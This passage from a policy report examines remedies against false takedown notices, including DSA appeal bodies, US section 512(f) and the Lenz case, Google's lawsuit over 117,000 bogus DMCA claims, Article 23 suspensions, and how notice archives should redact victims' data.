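The Appeals Centre rows count only cases in which reviewers saw the content. Few people take a case that far unless they feel sure they are right, so the decisions these bodies review are far worse than the average platform decision. The 63% still shows that appeals serve genuine complainants as well as uploaders.

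Of the Appeals Centre's roughly 10,300 decisions, 7,378 were default decisions in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the content. Suspended users fared worst: over 5,000 eligible people asked for a review, but the Appeals Centre received what it needed in fewer than 150 cases. At User Rights, 84.4% of all concluded cases went against the platform, compared with 72.1% of those in which its reviewers made a full legal assessment.

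Winning may not change anything, because the rulings are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that the content ended up as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms. In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform reversed itself before any ruling. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average, which is too slow for a news story. A Czech photographer complained to it in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude that followed Meta's rules, and got the picture back in March 2026. The Appeals Centre also does not accept disputes about copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts. These are among the most common grounds for the false complaints in the earlier cases, so victims of the best-documented attacks would have to find another dispute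 body or go to court.

### Suing the sender

Section 512(f) of US copyright law lets both the uploader and the host sue a sender who knowingly made a false claim of infringement, and recover damages and legal fees. The same rule covers people who lie in a counter-notice. But the damage must result from the host relying on the lie, so the sender of a false notice that the host rejects usually owes nothing.

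The best-known case began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing to a Prince song. Universal Music had YouTube remove it. Lenz got it restored about six weeks later by filing a counter-notice, then sued with the EFF's help. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *Lenz v. Universal* that copyright owners must consider fair use, the American exception that allows some unlicensed copying, before they send a notice. But it also ruled that an owner who honestly believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. The two sides settled in 2018.

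Under the ruling, victims can sue senders who never considered fair use, but the victims must prove what the sender was thinking. The recent Massachusetts decision against citizen journalists takes the same approach. The $125,000 that Diebold paid students in 2004 remains unusual. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) says that section 512(f) "has no real teeth".

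In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, accusing them of using at least 65 Google accounts to target more than 117,000 web addresses with false copyright notices. Many of the addresses belonged to T-shirt shops that competed with the men's own. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, the notices used invented names and the names of celebrities such as Elon Musk. The men also allegedly promoted the scheme in a YouTube video whose title advertised fake DMCA complaints as a quick way to the top of Google.

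The men never appeared in court, so in September 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment against them (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). It permanently barred them from sending Google false copyright notices, creating Google accounts or using Google's services to promote their websites. Google (2023) had asked for damages in its complaint but did not seek them in the end.

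Google took more than ten months to get an order against two men on the other side of the world, and it needed evidence that only Google had. A small shop that the men targeted could not have linked the 65 accounts. The order may stop them if they obey it, but TorrentFreak doubts that it will affect other scammers much.

### Suspending the sender

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones, and no court order is needed. The platform must warn the sender first, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable time. In deciding whether to suspend someone, the platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the person's intent. The same rule applies to people who frequently file manifestly unfounded appeals.

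Platforms seem to use the rule almost entirely against appeals. The largest platforms' own DSA reports for the second half of 2025 add up to 438 suspensions for unfounded notices and 1,654,304 for unfounded appeals, 1,516,915 of them on YouTube. Many of these appeals may have been spam, but a person who contests every one of 50 false strikes could also look like someone abusing the appeals system. A platform should never suspend an uploader's appeals during a burst of reports against that uploader.

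Companies may count differently, so these figures warrant some caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares platforms' DSA reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions and finds that the numbers often differ by a factor of ten or more. X reported hundreds of thousands of actions that followed notices, but the database contained none.

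YouTube punishes false copyright claims much more often. It says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. Its reviewers caught about 94,000 abusive webform requests in half a year, or roughly 190,000 a year, so it may close one account for every two to ten such requests it catches. In the earlier model, this makes the chance of punishment, *s*, fairly high. But for someone who uses throwaway accounts, the penalty, *F*, is only the price of a new one.

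### Whom penalties deter

Penalties work best on senders who can be identified and have a business to lose. After Automattic publicly identified Enforcity as an abusive sender, the company, which has customers to keep, said it was refining its software's checks. Publicity would not deter a man who uses one name in his email address and another on WhatsApp.

Honest people usually give their real names and read warnings. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 complaints are false, and a stern notice about penalties deters 10% of the liars and 5% of the genuine complainants. The notice would prevent six false complaints and lose 47 genuine ones. The percentages are invented, but people whom the police or an employer has already disbelieved may well be easier to scare than professional extortionists.

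Victims also have reason to fear that their abusers will use the penalties for false claims against them. A woman who uses copyright law to take down a picture may mistakenly believe she owns the copyright. Under *Lenz*, her honest belief protects her. If section 512(f) punished unreasonable mistakes, it would catch more careless companies, but it would also let a wealthy abuser sue her. Congress could get most of the benefit by applying the stricter standard only to those who send notices in bulk.

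Platforms can draw a similar line by penalizing people for proven lies, not for rejected reports. A rule suspending people after three rejections would also penalize genuine victims who kept trying an unresponsive form, such as X's nudity form in the Michigan experiment. A forged document, an altered date or a sender who claims to be several people is much better evidence of dishonesty than a rejection. In most other cases, the platform can give the person's future reports less weight and still let them use the form.

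### Public archives of notices

People who receive a false notice often learn more from other people's notices than from their own. A notice that looks genuine by itself can look suspicious beside others with the same wording, such as the 180 that Tax Policy Associates found in the Lumen archive. A publisher whose story has disappeared from Google can also search Lumen for the request behind the removal. Automattic generally tells its users about complaints against them unless the law forbids it.

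Summary statistics reveal much less than raw data, and their updates can stop without warning. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, reports that the public page listing copyright requests to Google Search had not changed since early May 2026. The raw data, which Google kept updating, showed another 3.4 billion reported links. It also showed, as the frozen page could not, that most links reported by November's top sender, Pornhub's parent company Aylo, were not in Google's index.

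The EU's database covers far more kinds of decision, but it holds platforms' statements of reasons, without personal data, rather than the notices themselves, so it cannot show that one sender has used the same false story against 40 newspapers.

An unredacted archive of requests to remove intimate images would repeat the abuse. When a search engine removes a link, the picture usually stays on the original site, so anyone who read a public copy of the request could find it. Publishing the victim's name does harm even without the link, because anyone who searches for her could learn that such a picture exists.

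An archive of requests can hide names, contact details, links and personal stories and still be useful. It could publish the date, the platform, the legal ground, whether a representative sent the request, and what the platform decided, and replace each sender's name with a consistent code. Researchers could then see that one "representative" had filed 300 requests about 200 people, and ask the archive for controlled access to the originals. They would still have to find out whether the sender was a liar or a victims' helpline, which would also send many similarly worded requests.

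Redaction can also protect the wrong party. One notice sent for Netflix reached the Lumen archive with part of Netflix's web address blacked out. Companies that file copyright notices in bulk have little claim to anonymity, and hiding their names or the pages they target makes false claims harder to find. An archive should therefore redact according to who could be hurt by publication, hiding nearly everything about a victim of intimate-image abuse and almost nothing about a bulk sender.
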